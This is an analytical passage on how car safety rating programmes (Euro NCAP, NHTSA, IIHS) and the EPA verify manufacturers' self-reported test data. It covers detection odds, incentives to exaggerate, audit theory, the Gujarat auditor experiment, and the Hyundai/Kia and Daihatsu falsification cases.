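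The pilots suggest that an honestly built model carries over reasonably well. Two laboratories tested a small petrol or diesel SUV and a larger electric one in all five cases. The ISO scores for acceleration were all above 0.6, except on the smaller SUV's passenger side, where the head and chest still scored above 0.5. Three pilots in China gave similar results, but the task was easier because the simulations used the pulse measured on the sled.

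The simulations failed to reproduce the lower-leg measurements. They greatly overestimated one measure of shin loading in the first car and greatly underestimated it in the second. Knee movement reached a score of 0.5 in only two configurations. Klug and colleagues suspect a mixture of scatter in the tests and poor models of the dummy and footwell, but couldn't separate these causes. Euro NCAP therefore leaves the lower legs out of the simulated assessment. It awards their 1.25 of the 5 simulation points by default, unless a dummy exceeds the limits for shin loading in a physical test.

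The thresholds were a compromise between trust in the results and what manufacturers could achieve with reasonable effort, and they seem to favour the manufacturers. Apart from the legs and a few other difficult areas, such as the neck and lower back, nearly everything the pilots produced passes the limit of 0.5. The 30% margin is even looser. Suppose a dummy's head strikes something hard and the sled test gives a HIC15 of 650, while the simulation gave 450. The difference is 28.6% of the 700 limit, so this reading passes, even though 450 is green and 650 is brown, the second-worst colour. The sled case keeps its measured score, but the results for the three cases without a sled test come from the same model.

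Euro NCAP has also started to collect simulations with human body models, which represent bones and soft tissue instead of a dummy. A manufacturer that doesn't submit them can earn only half the simulation points. Euro NCAP plans to score the simulated results by 2029, but it won't be able to check them directly, because nobody can put the corresponding human on a sled. Klug and colleagues therefore want a traceability system to show that a manufacturer hadn't altered its model between cases. Dummy simulations need traceability too, because Euro NCAP forbids such changes but sees only the results. A manufacturer could use an accurate model for the frontal cases it knows will go on the sled and a more flattering one for the rest.

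## What a few random checks detect and when honest claims pay

A laboratory tests only a few cells, and Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's results for the rest, whether they are simulated or simply stated. A few tests will usually miss a small amount of overclaiming. That matters less if a manufacturer can't expect to gain points by overclaiming, which depends on how many points it loses when a check fails. The calculations below use the July 2026 rules and assume at first that a test always shows whether a claim is true.

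### The chance of finding a false claim

Suppose a share q of the claims is false and the laboratory checks n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − q of landing on a true claim, so all n land on true claims with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one false claim is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table gives this chance for the numbers of checks Euro NCAP uses. The last row shows the largest number of braking checks one car can face on the track.

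| Checks | 1% false | 5% false | 10% false | 20% false | 50% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 129 | 73% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ten random checks will probably expose a manufacturer that exaggerates its results at one point in ten, but they will nearly always miss one that exaggerates at one point in a hundred. Three checks, the usual number for the standard range of a braking scenario, will miss the first manufacturer almost three times out of four.

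The formula treats the draws as independent, but the laboratory never tests the same cell twice, which slightly raises the chance of finding a false result on a small grid. If 2 of 20 cells are false, three checks find at least one of them 28% of the time, compared with the 27% the formula gives.

Two other factors make detection less likely. Some head-impact tests, including two of the ten in Euro NCAP's worked example, are on spots predicted to be red, so they can't reveal exaggeration. The other eight would detect a 10% share of false claims only 57% of the time. A test of a false claim can also fail to expose it, because of the tolerance or a lucky rerun. If this happens half the time, the effective value of q is halved, and the chance of detecting a 10% share with ten checks falls from 65% to 40%.

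The same formula shows how much a clean result proves. If no check fails, the usual 95% upper bound on the false share is the value of q at which a clean result would have had a chance of only 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. It is 63% after three clean checks, 45% after five, 26% after ten and 1% after 300. A manufacturer that had invented two-fifths of its claims in a scenario would still have about an 8% chance of passing all five checks.

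Combining the scenarios gives a much tighter bound. If a car passes all 129 track checks, the bound on the average false share is 2.3%. But this is an average over the whole car, so the false claims could all be in one scenario that gets only three checks. Euro NCAP could also combine results across models. Ten models with 129 clean checks each would lower the bound to about 0.2%, and a manufacturer that exaggerated a little on every model would eventually stand out. The braking protocol doesn't provide for keeping a running record across models.

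### Claiming green everywhere

If a car truly achieves green in a share p of the grid's cells and red in the rest, an honest manufacturer claims exactly that and gets a share p of the available points. How much would the manufacturer get by claiming green everywhere?

With the correction factor, which Euro NCAP uses for head impacts, a manufacturer that claims 100% green when the true share is p would get the same score on average as if it had claimed honestly. On average, a share p of the tested points turns out green, so the factor averages p and reduces the claimed 100% to p. This also works for other mixtures of colours, because test points are drawn in proportion to the predicted colours. In this example, exaggeration also makes no difference on average under the braking rules for virtual testing, since the manufacturer keeps the share of its claim that passed.

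The rules for self-claims are stricter. With five checks, the manufacturer keeps everything if all five pass, which has a probability of p^5. It keeps 80% if four pass, which has a probability of 5p^4(1 − p), and otherwise it gets nothing. Its expected score is

p^5 + 0.8 × 5p^4(1 − p) = 4p^4 − 3p^5

With three checks, the same reasoning gives 2p^2 − p^3. The table compares these results with the honest score:

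| Cells truly green | Honest claim | Correction factor or virtual testing | Self-claim, three checks | Self-claim, five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 89.1% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 76.8% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 15.6% |

A manufacturer loses many points for a large exaggeration in its self-claim but very few for a small one. If it claims green everywhere when 5% of the cells are red, it loses on average about 1.4% of its honest score with five checks, and 0.25% with three, the number used in 23 of the 27 braking grids. The loss is small because the extra penalty for self-claims applies only if two checks fail in the same scenario, which is rare when few claims are false. With three checks, the expected loss as a share of the honest score is the square of the false share, so halving the false share cuts the loss to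 a quarter.

The acceptance limits add some risk, because Euro NCAP investigates if the correction factor on the head-impact grid is below 0.85. A manufacturer that claims green everywhere needs at least nine green results out of ten to avoid an investigation. It falls short 9% of the time if 95% of the points are truly green, 26% of the time if 90% are, and 62% of the time if 80% are. The risk of an investigation is probably a stronger deterrent than the correction factor itself.

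In virtual testing, the model must match at least 75% of the track tests in a cluster of scenarios. Suppose a manufacturer claims that every cell in the crossing cluster is green when 20% are red, and the model fails to match the track test in every red cell. With 59 tests, the model would still pass about four times out of five.

### When exaggeration is a good bet

Even when a false claim gains nothing on average, not every manufacturer will be indifferent between making one and claiming honestly. The scenario where another car crosses at a junction has five checks and is worth 6 points for the standard range. If 80% of the cells are green, an honest claim earns 4.8 points for certain. A manufacturer that claims green everywhere has a 33% chance of getting all 6 points. It has a 41% chance of exactly one failure, which leaves it with 4.8 points, the same as an honest claim. In the remaining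 26% of cases, it gets at most 3.6 points if it simulated its results and nothing if it made a self-claim.

A manufacturer whose car is comfortably above the five-star threshold has no reason to take this bet. But if a car would get 69 points for Crash Avoidance with honest claims, one short of the five-star threshold in 2026, the bet gives its manufacturer a one-in-three chance of a fifth star. Losing a few points may not matter if the car would still get four stars. Thresholds create this temptation even when the scoring is neutral on average.

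Exaggeration can sometimes raise a manufacturer's expected score. One cause is the stepped scoring of the extended range, where only a grid with no red cells gets full points. Suppose the car performs in nine of ten extended cells. An honest claim earns 75% of the extended-range points. If the manufacturer claims all ten cells, the two checks miss the false one 80% of the time, and the manufacturer gets full points. Its expected score is then 80% of the points with a self-claim and 90% with virtual testing. The gain is small, because the whole extended range is worth only 6 of the 60 points for frontal collisions.

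Another cause is that Euro NCAP counts passed and failed cells without regard to their colours. Suppose a pedestrian grid has 20 standard cells, ten truly yellow and ten red. An honest claim is worth 7.5 cell points. If the manufacturer falsely claims that two of the red cells are green, the claim rises to 9.5. On average, ten-twelfths of the checks pass, which leaves about 7.9 points with virtual testing and about 7.8 with a self-claim. Each false green cell adds a full point to the claim, but when it fails, the manufacturer loses a share of a claim made up mostly of yellow cells, which are worth only 0.75 points each. The correction factor avoids this because it compares points instead of counting passes.

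### Claims that are one colour too high

A manufacturer that exaggerates by only one colour does much worse under the braking rules than under the correction factor. Suppose it claims green for a whole grid, but 20% of the cells are really yellow. An honest claim would earn 95% of the points, and so would the exaggerated claim, on average, after the correction factor, because each yellow cell is overstated by only a quarter of a point. The braking rules count each of these cells as a complete failure, so with three checks the manufacturer keeps only 80% of the points on average with virtual testing and 77% with a self-claim.

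Under these rules, raising a cell from one colour to the next always lowers the expected score, because it adds at most a quarter of a point and the expected loss from failed checks is larger. This gives manufacturers a good reason not to round up a doubtful yellow. But a manufacturer that has decided to make a false claim has no reason to make a modest one, since the penalty for a failed cell is the same whether it claimed yellow or green.

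Claims within the tolerance, however, pass the check. On the head-impact grid, for example, the limit for green is 650 on the Head Injury Criterion, but a spot predicted to be green passes with a result of up to 722. The bands are 350 wide, so if results are evenly spread within them, a manufacturer can claim green for about 21% of its yellow spots. The tolerance grows with the measured value, so the manufacturer can also claim yellow for 32% of its orange spots and orange for 43% of its brown ones. For the car in Euro NCAP's worked example, this would add about 8 grid points, or 0.3 of the 10 points for head impacts, not counting any gain from false claims at red spots.

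In practice, the gain would be smaller because test results vary. The permitted variation in the headform's speed alone can change the result by about 4.5%, so a careful manufacturer would claim green only up to around 690. Even so, the highest-scoring prediction isn't always the correct one, and a manufacturer that follows the colour limits exactly scores slightly lower than one that uses the tolerance.

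The tolerance helps much less at the edge of green in emergency braking. It allows an impact at just under 2 km/h, but a car braking at 9 metres per second squared loses its last 2 km/h in less than 2 centimetres, so few cars will miss a full stop by so little.

### Bad luck and cautious claims

Even an honest manufacturer can fail a check, because a car doesn't perform identically on every run. Suppose a car achieves the claimed result in 90% of runs at every cell. Without reruns, it would pass all three of three checks 73% of the time. A manufacturer that claims its own results would keep 89% of its points on average with three checks and 85% with five.

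The option of two extra runs solves most of this problem. The chance of passing a cell becomes

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.981

The manufacturer then keeps about 98% of its points on average with either number of checks. But over 129 track checks, the car would fail about 13 first runs, and the manufacturer would pay for 26 more runs. Two or three cells would still fail. The reruns help only when failures are due to chance. If the laboratory's track or target differs from the one the manufacturer used, the car may fail every time.

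On the braking grid, unlike the head-impact grid, a lucky result in one cell can't offset an unlucky one in another, so variation can only lower the score. Even so, modest claims are not necessarily always the best choice.

If a car always achieves yellow in one cell and sometimes achieves green, on a grid that is otherwise reliably green, claiming yellow for that cell gives up a quarter of a point for certain. Claiming green is better on average if the cell's chance of passing, with reruns, is above roughly 75%. Green can therefore be a sensible claim even if the car stops in time in only about 60% of single runs, because reruns raise its chance of passing to about that threshold.

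When another vehicle crosses the car's path, a cell can only be green or red, and red earns no points. With virtual testing, claiming green for any cell that might pass therefore raises the expected score, but with a self-claim, claiming doubtful cells can lower it. Suppose 60% of the cells are certain to pass and the other 40% each have a 30% chance, even with reruns. A manufacturer that claims every cell can expect 72% of the points with virtual testing but only 49% with a self-claim and five checks. If it claims only the certain cells, it gets 60% either way. A self-claiming manufacturer should therefore mark the doubtful cells red, which also takes them out of the draw for checks.

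A manufacturer may also claim less than it could because it has enough points for five stars and doesn't want to risk them, or because it wants to avoid paying for reruns. Its published score then understates the car's performance. This is less serious for buyers than an overstated score, but it makes cars harder to compare, since two equally good cars can get different scores if one maker is more cautious.

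Tax authorities face a related difficulty. Slemrod (1988) points out that taxpayers can't be sure what income an auditor would find, because the tax code is vague in its details and auditors' judgements vary. This uncertainty affects what people report, as do the frequency of audits and the size of the penalties.

### The condition for honesty

The economic theory of audits builds on the theory of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats offending as a choice that depends on the likely gain, the chance of punishment and its severity. For a manufacturer that cares only about its average score, this gives a simple condition. Let d be the chance that the checks expose a false claim, L the points the manufacturer then loses compared with an honest claim, and G the points it gains if the checks miss it. Honesty pays if

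d × L > (1 − d) × G

The rarer detection is, the larger the loss has to be. With a 15% chance of detection, the loss must be more than 5.7 times the gain.

Euro NCAP's rules are exactly at this limit when a grid has 20 standard cells, 19 are truly green, one is red, and the manufacturer claims green for all 20. Three checks have a 15% chance of including the false cell. If they miss it, the manufacturer gains 5% of the points. If they include it, the manufacturer keeps two-thirds of the points it claimed instead of the 95% it would have got honestly, a loss of 28.3 percentage points. The expected loss equals the expected gain, since 0.15 × 28.3 and 0.85 × 5 both come to 4.25. The result is the same for a self-claim, because one false cell can't fail two checks. A manufacturer can therefore add one false green cell to an otherwise green scenario without lowering its expected score.

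Becker's approach suggests an inexpensive remedy, because a programme can raise the penalty without paying for more tests. But a harsher penalty also hits honest manufacturers that have bad luck. The next table shows the average score for a single false cell among 20, where an honest claim would earn 95%, and for an honest self-claim whose cells each pass 98.1% of the time:

| Share kept after one failure in three | One false cell among 20 | Honest claim with some bad luck |
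|---|---|---|
| 67%, as now | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| 0% | 85.0% | 94.4% |

If the manufacturer kept only half its claim after one failure, it would lose 2.5 percentage points for the false cell, while the honest manufacturer would lose only 0.9 points more than now. That looks like a reasonable trade-off for making small exaggerations unprofitable. Cancelling the whole claim would deter exaggeration more strongly, but the honest manufacturer would lose almost 4 points, and there would probably be many disputes over single test runs.

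The condition leaves out damage to a manufacturer's reputation, which would add to L. That damage is hard to estimate, and it may be small, because Euro NCAP keeps manufacturers' data confidential. The condition also applies only to deliberate exaggeration. A manufacturer that sincerely trusts a faulty simulation isn't weighing gains against penalties, so only detection can correct the error.

A second line of theory concerns which reports to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses contracts where only one party knows the outcome unless someone pays to verify it. A lender, for example, has reason to check a borrower's report that a project failed, since the borrower would like to repay less, but no reason to check a report of success that leads to full repayment. The braking draw excludes red cells by the same logic, because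 nobody gains points by claiming red.

In later work on audits, the best policy under very general conditions is to audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports prove true. Euro NCAP audits at random but doesn't really reward accuracy. A manufacturer whose braking predictions all hold just keeps its claim, and a head-impact correction factor above 1 goes to a manufacturer whose predictions were too cautious, not to one whose predictions were accurate. One possible reward would be to charge accurate manufacturers for fewer tests on their next model.

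*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a closer parallel to a rating programme with a fixed test budget. Someone divides a good among several people who all want as much as possible, and can check only some of their claims. The best scheme randomly audits people who claim more than a certain amount. Those audited receive their full claim if they told the truth and nothing if they lied. Euro NCAP instead spreads its checks in proportion to the predicted colours, so a green cell is no more likely to be drawn than a brown one, although a false green is worth four times as much. Checking green cells more often would make the most valuable lies riskier, but Euro NCAP would then have to weight the results to keep the score fair.

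### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These calculations assume that people respond to incentives as the theory predicts. The best evidence that they do comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how private auditors reported on factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

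Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The plant chose and paid the auditor, which gave the auditor a reason to report whatever the plant wanted. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

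The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
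- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants. The auditors were not warned, and the results did not affect their pay. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

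Under the old system, many of the reports were false. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and placed 73% in the narrow range just below it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks found it.

The new system cut this gap by about 80%, but some false reporting remained. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new one. At least part of the improvement therefore came from firms changing their behavior when their incentives changed, rather than from more honest firms joining the new system.

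These results can't all be credited to the back-checks, because the plants in the new system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in business. An auditor could easily pocket higher pay if nothing else changed, and random assignment alone would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

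The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay at the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for trends over time. This suggests that pay mattered, but all the auditors in the new system switched at the same time, so something else might have changed too. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they hadn't expected back-checks, but not at plants under the new system, where they already expected them. The researchers call this evidence on back-checks tentative.

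Gujarat's experience applies only partly to car ratings. Manufacturers report on their own products, so Euro NCAP can't assign the reporting to someone with no stake in the result. But it could assign the laboratories, which sponsors normally choose and pay. Euro NCAP already bars a make from using the same laboratory more than three times in a row. Before the experiment, Gujarat had a similar limit of three consecutive years, along with the threat of losing accreditation, yet false reports were common. This doesn't show that test laboratories are dishonest, and Euro NCAP has other safeguards, but a rotation rule alone is weak protection.

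The colleges also checked a larger share of the results. They repeated a fifth of the readings, while ten headform tests cover about 4% of the ordinary points on a car. The researchers judged auditors on their accuracy across many readings, so a consistent bias showed up in the average even when no single reading proved it. Euro NCAP could similarly judge a manufacturer on its record across several models.

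The regulator had taken part in the study from the start. In *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes and helped fund the study, says that this involvement and the clear findings on false reports helped the experiment influence regulation. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but say that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effect might fade over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

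More honest reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

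This pattern matches the penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants just over the limit risked little by reporting accurately, much as a manufacturer risks little from a check when only one of its 20 claims is false.

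## Other schemes that rely on manufacturers' data, and cases of false data

Euro NCAP tests every car it rates and checks a few of the manufacturer's claims for each. By contrast, NHTSA, which runs the US government's programme, accepts most manufacturers' reports on driver-assistance systems without testing the cars itself, but puts a few models through the full procedure each year.

### NHTSA's checkmarks

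NHTSA's website shows a checkmark, rather than a star rating, beside each recommended driver-assistance system that a model has and that meets NHTSA's criteria. For years there were four recommended systems: forward collision warning, lane departure warning, automatic braking, and a system that adds braking force when the driver brakes too gently. Since model year 2011, manufacturers have earned the checkmark by running the prescribed tests and reporting the results.

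The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in March 2024. According to its report, *Driver Assistance Technologies*, NHTSA had tested an average of 16 models per model year over the previous six years and had removed a checkmark from an average of two vehicles a year over the previous five.

Ten failures in 80 tests is about one tested model in eight, which seems high when the manufacturers had reported that all of them passed. NHTSA calls its verification tests random. If it does choose the models at random, a similar share of the untested ones would probably have failed too, and those kept their checkmarks. This estimate is rough because, with only 80 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 21%.

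NHTSA has also found inconsistencies in manufacturers' submissions, and it suspects, plausibly, that many stem from unfamiliarity with its test procedures. Even if an error is innocent, a buyer whose car doesn't warn in time is harmed just as much.

A model that fails NHTSA's test gets no credit for the system, whatever the manufacturer reported. NHTSA's policy on self-reported data adds no fine and no closer scrutiny of the company's other models, so apart from embarrassment, the manufacturer ends up roughly where an honest report would have put it. The chance of detection is also small. If 200 models had checkmarks and NHTSA tested 16 a year, any particular model would have an 8% chance of being tested that year.

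Buyers may also think a checkmark means more than it does. GAO points out that a lane departure warning system could pass by sounding an alert in 20 of 30 runs at 45 mph, and that NHTSA's website didn't explain this. NHTSA officials agreed that a short description would be useful.

### The decision of December 2024

In December 2024, NHTSA decided to add four more systems: automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention. The decision also set out a ten-year plan for the programme, as GAO had recommended.

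NHTSA also had to decide how far to trust manufacturers' data. In 2022 it proposed accepting results only from its contracted laboratories. Honda and others objected that these laboratories might not have enough capacity, so some cars would miss credit they deserved. Bosch, which supplies parts to carmakers, opposed self-reporting altogether. It pointed to Euro NCAP, which requires an approved laboratory to do the testing. However, Euro NCAP's laboratories now test only a small part of each braking grid.

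Because of the shortage of laboratories, NHTSA still lets manufacturers test in-house or hire any laboratory in the world, as long as they follow its procedures and use a car identical to those on sale in the United States. It does not accept simulated results for these systems because it sees too little evidence that simulations would show whether a car meets the criteria. NHTSA may require manufacturers to use particular laboratories when it updates the window stickers on new cars.

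One test laboratory, IDIADA, suggested a "GRID approach" to lane keeping, in which the manufacturer would report every result and NHTSA would verify some of them. This is essentially Euro NCAP's method. NHTSA chose instead to run every condition itself on the cars it selects. Its test data support this choice, because they show weaknesses that a draw of three cells could easily miss. When six 2019 models drifted towards a lane marking at a given sideways speed, they typically passed with one type of line, solid or dashed, and failed with the other. Some systems also passed on one side of the car and failed on the other.

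The new lane keeping test consists of up to 50 runs. The car drifts to the left or right across various types of line, at five sideways speeds between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second, and may not cross the line by more than 0.3 metres. The car gets one attempt at each run and must pass them all. NHTSA argues that repeat attempts could mislead buyers about a system's reliability. In the agency's earlier research, only one of 11 cars stayed within the limit in every combination of speed, side and line type tested.

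Even a car that rarely fails a run can fail this standard. If runs are independent, a car that succeeds in 99% of them has only a 61% chance of passing all 50. At 99.9%, the chance is 95%. A manufacturer testing in private could start again after a bad run, while NHTSA stops at the first failure. A single failed check would therefore be weak evidence of false reporting by the manufacturer, which is a drawback if NHTSA ever wants to impose a serious penalty for one.

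### Pedestrian protection and the delay

For pedestrian impacts, NHTSA combined its own method with Euro NCAP's. The manufacturer reports a measured or predicted result for every head and leg impact point. It may use simulation here if physical tests on a production-level car support the simulation. Unlike in Europe, it can't mark any points as unpredictable. A car that scores at least 21.6 out of 36 gets credit on NHTSA's website.

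NHTSA then tests some of the models that have received credit. It replaces the manufacturer's leg results with its own. For the head results, it tests ten impact points and calculates a correction factor, using the same colour bands and 10% tolerance as Euro NCAP.

In NHTSA's worked example, the manufacturer predicted 5.25 points for the ten locations and the car earned 4.5, so the correction factor is 0.857. This lowers the head score from 10.72 to 9.53 out of 18. With the leg results, the car has 22.447 points, which is above the 21.6-point threshold, so it keeps its credit. It would still have kept it if two of the ten locations had each tested one colour worse than they did, but not if three had. Because NHTSA publishes only whether a car reached the threshold, an exaggerated prediction doesn't affect the published result unless the corrected score falls below it.

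NHTSA planned to introduce all this for 2026 models, but in September 2025 it postponed the changes by a year (NHTSA, 2025). A group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency hadn't published its pedestrian crash test procedures (Claims Journal, 2025). According to *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, 2026 models can still earn checkmarks for the new driver-assistance systems. Those models keep the checkmarks for 2027 if no hardware or software change affects the systems' performance in the tests.

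Tesla Model Ys built on or after 12 November 2025 were the first vehicles to pass the four new driver-assistance tests, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. The announcement does not specify whether Tesla or NHTSA ran the tests. In May 2026, NHTSA proposed also adding automatic braking in reverse.

### Manufacturer tests at the Insurance Institute

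IIHS, the insurers' rating programme, also bases some ratings on manufacturers' tests, but it is more selective about whose tests it accepts. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) sets out the conditions as they stood in October 2024:

| Model | Crash tests IIHS accepts from the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Redesign of a model IIHS has rated | Side impact and small overlap on both sides |
| New model from a manufacturer with a record at IIHS | Side impact, and small overlap on the passenger's side if the driver's side did well |
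| New model from a manufacturer without one | Small overlap on the passenger's side only, on the same condition |

For the passenger-side test, "did well" means a good rating on the driver's side in a crash that IIHS itself ran. IIHS's comparison of small SUVs had shown that this rating is weak evidence about the passenger's side. The manufacturer still has to crash a car on that side and send IIHS the results, so IIHS isn't inferring one side from the other.

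IIHS accepts a manufacturer's emergency-braking results only if several of the manufacturer's models have already done well in such tests. It never accepts manufacturers' results for headlights or for the newer moderate overlap test. The policy gives no reason, but excluding headlights makes sense because an engineer preparing a test car would be tempted to adjust their aim. *About our tests* explains that IIHS staff measure headlights as they arrive from the dealer, because few owners ever adjust them.

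Before IIHS publishes a rating, the manufacturer must send video, photographs, measurements of how far the structure moved into the cabin, and the full sensor recordings from the dummies for a crash test. For a braking test, it must send video and speed data. IIHS can ask for more if anything is unclear. These requirements make it difficult to invent a result, because dozens of measurements would have to be consistent with one another and with the video.

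However, the policy does not provide for a repeat crash, so IIHS relies on close study of one test that somebody else ran. If the manufacturer had strengthened the test car, the rating would be wrong even though the data were genuine. The car has to be "production-representative", but the manufacturer supplies it, whereas IIHS buys the cars for its own crash tests from dealers. IIHS also destroys the detailed data once it has settled the rating. This protects trade secrets, but IIHS cannot go back to the old files if doubts about a manufacturer arise later.

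IIHS replaced this policy with a second version in August 2025, according to its *Test protocols and technical information* page. The page also has forms for manufacturers to submit physical or simulated results for IIHS's new whiplash test.

### Fuel-economy labels

The fuel-economy label on new cars in the United States also depends on manufacturers' tests, but the government repeats a much larger share of them. Manufacturers test their cars, usually pre-production prototypes, in their own laboratories. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats about 15% to 20% of the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

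EPA chooses some cars at random and others because their mileage is surprisingly high, would be the best in their class, or is just high enough to avoid the federal gas guzzler tax. Checking the last two groups makes sense because a small exaggeration would benefit the manufacturer most there. When EPA tests a car, EPA's result normally becomes the official one.

However, repeating a laboratory test can miss errors in the data used to set it up. The car runs on rollers, which have to resist it as much as the air and the road would. To find the right setting, the manufacturer lets the car coast in neutral on a track and records how quickly it slows down. EPA's laboratory usually uses the manufacturer's figures. If those figures are too favourable, the car uses less fuel in both the manufacturer's laboratory and EPA's than it would on the road, and the two results agree.

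### Hyundai and Kia

That is where Hyundai and its sister company Kia went wrong. In 2012, EPA tested a Hyundai Elantra from that model year, and the results didn't match Hyundai's data. EPA then extended its investigation to other Hyundai and Kia models. It credits its audit testing with the discovery, but owners had also been complaining that their cars used more fuel than the label promised, so the discovery wasn't purely a success for random selection.

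In November 2012, the two companies lowered the mileage figures for about 900,000 cars from model years 2011 to 2013. Most figures fell by one or two miles per gallon, and the largest correction was six, for the Kia Soul on the highway. The average across the companies' 2012 models fell from 27 to 26 miles per gallon, so the companies had overstated it by about 4%.

According to EPA and the US Justice Department, the companies had favoured coasting tests at temperatures that suited their cars, used runs with a tailwind, and picked good results instead of averaging them all. Hyundai and Kia blamed procedural errors and settled in 2014 without admitting liability. By then the case covered almost 1.2 million cars. The settlement had three main parts:

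- a civil penalty of $100 million
- the loss of greenhouse-gas credits worth an estimated $200 million or more
- about $50 million for independent checks and other measures to prevent a repeat

The first two alone total about $250 per car. The companies also compensated owners for the extra fuel, plus 15%. A manufacturer that loses one of NHTSA's checkmarks faces nothing comparable.

An error of 4% is hard to establish from one car, because test results vary and drivers' habits vary more. Hyundai and Kia were exposed partly because they used the same flawed method for many models. When many models share a flaw, a regulator has more chances to find it. In the earlier example of 200 models and 16 random tests, NHTSA would have an 8% chance of testing one particular model, but a 57% chance of testing at least one of ten models with the same fault.

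That only works if the regulator responds to a bad result by checking the manufacturer's other cars, as EPA did. Euro NCAP's braking rules limit the penalty for a failed self-claim to the scenario in which it failed. It would make sense to check similar claims after such a failure, at least when the manufacturer produced them all in the same way.

### Daihatsu

The Daihatsu case concerned legal approval rather than consumer ratings, but it shows what repeat tests can miss. In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that also makes cars for other brands, admitted that it had altered the door trim of cars used in side-impact approval tests. Staff had added a notch to make the trim less likely to break and leave a sharp edge. The cars on sale did not have the notch. The case involved about 88,000 cars, most of them sold as the Toyota Yaris Ativ.

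A whistleblower had revealed this. The following month, Daihatsu found that it had also submitted results from one side of each vehicle as results for the other side for two hybrid SUVs.

An independent committee then investigated and reported in December 2023. It found another 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models and three engines. The oldest dated from 1989, and they became more common after 2014. The committee sorted them into three groups:

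| Type of irregularity | Cases |
|---|---|
| False statements in test reports | 143 |
| Improper changes to the test car or the set-up | 28 |
| Manipulated measurements | 3 |

In some crash tests, for example, staff used a timer to fire the airbags, which the car's own sensors should have triggered. In a test of head restraints, they reported results from one front seat as results from the other.

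The committee traced the conduct mainly to very tight development schedules, which left no time to repeat a failed approval test. It held senior management responsible for this pressure. Managers knew too little about what happened in the test department, and nobody independent of that department checked its reports properly.

The authorities had little chance of noticing Daihatsu's irregularities. They witness some approval tests but accept the manufacturer's own reports for others, and most of the irregularities were false entries in such reports. Even an official watching the test would have had trouble detecting the airbag irregularity, because an airbag fired by a timer at the right moment looks the same as one fired by a sensor.

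Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models in December 2023. In January 2024, Japan's transport ministry moved to revoke the approval of three small trucks, sold by Daihatsu, Toyota and Mazda. But the ministry had the cars then in production retested and found that they met the standards, and by April it had lifted its last restrictions on shipments.

Those retests showed that most of Daihatsu's cars could have passed, even though the company had falsified the evidence. Random verification would therefore usually have missed the falsification, because a laboratory that repeated a few tests would have confirmed the claimed results. This is partly reassuring for buyers, since false paperwork doesn't make a safe car less safe. But a company that habitually skips or fakes tests will eventually do so on a car that would have failed.

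In the case of the altered door trim, by contrast, the test car differed from the cars people bought. Rating programmes that choose their own cars, as Euro NCAP does, are well protected against this. They are less protected where manufacturers supply the evidence, as they do for Euro NCAP's sled tests and simulations and for some IIHS ratings.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What the manufacturer claims | Who picks the checks | Number of checks | Cost of a mismatch |
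|---|---|---|---|---|
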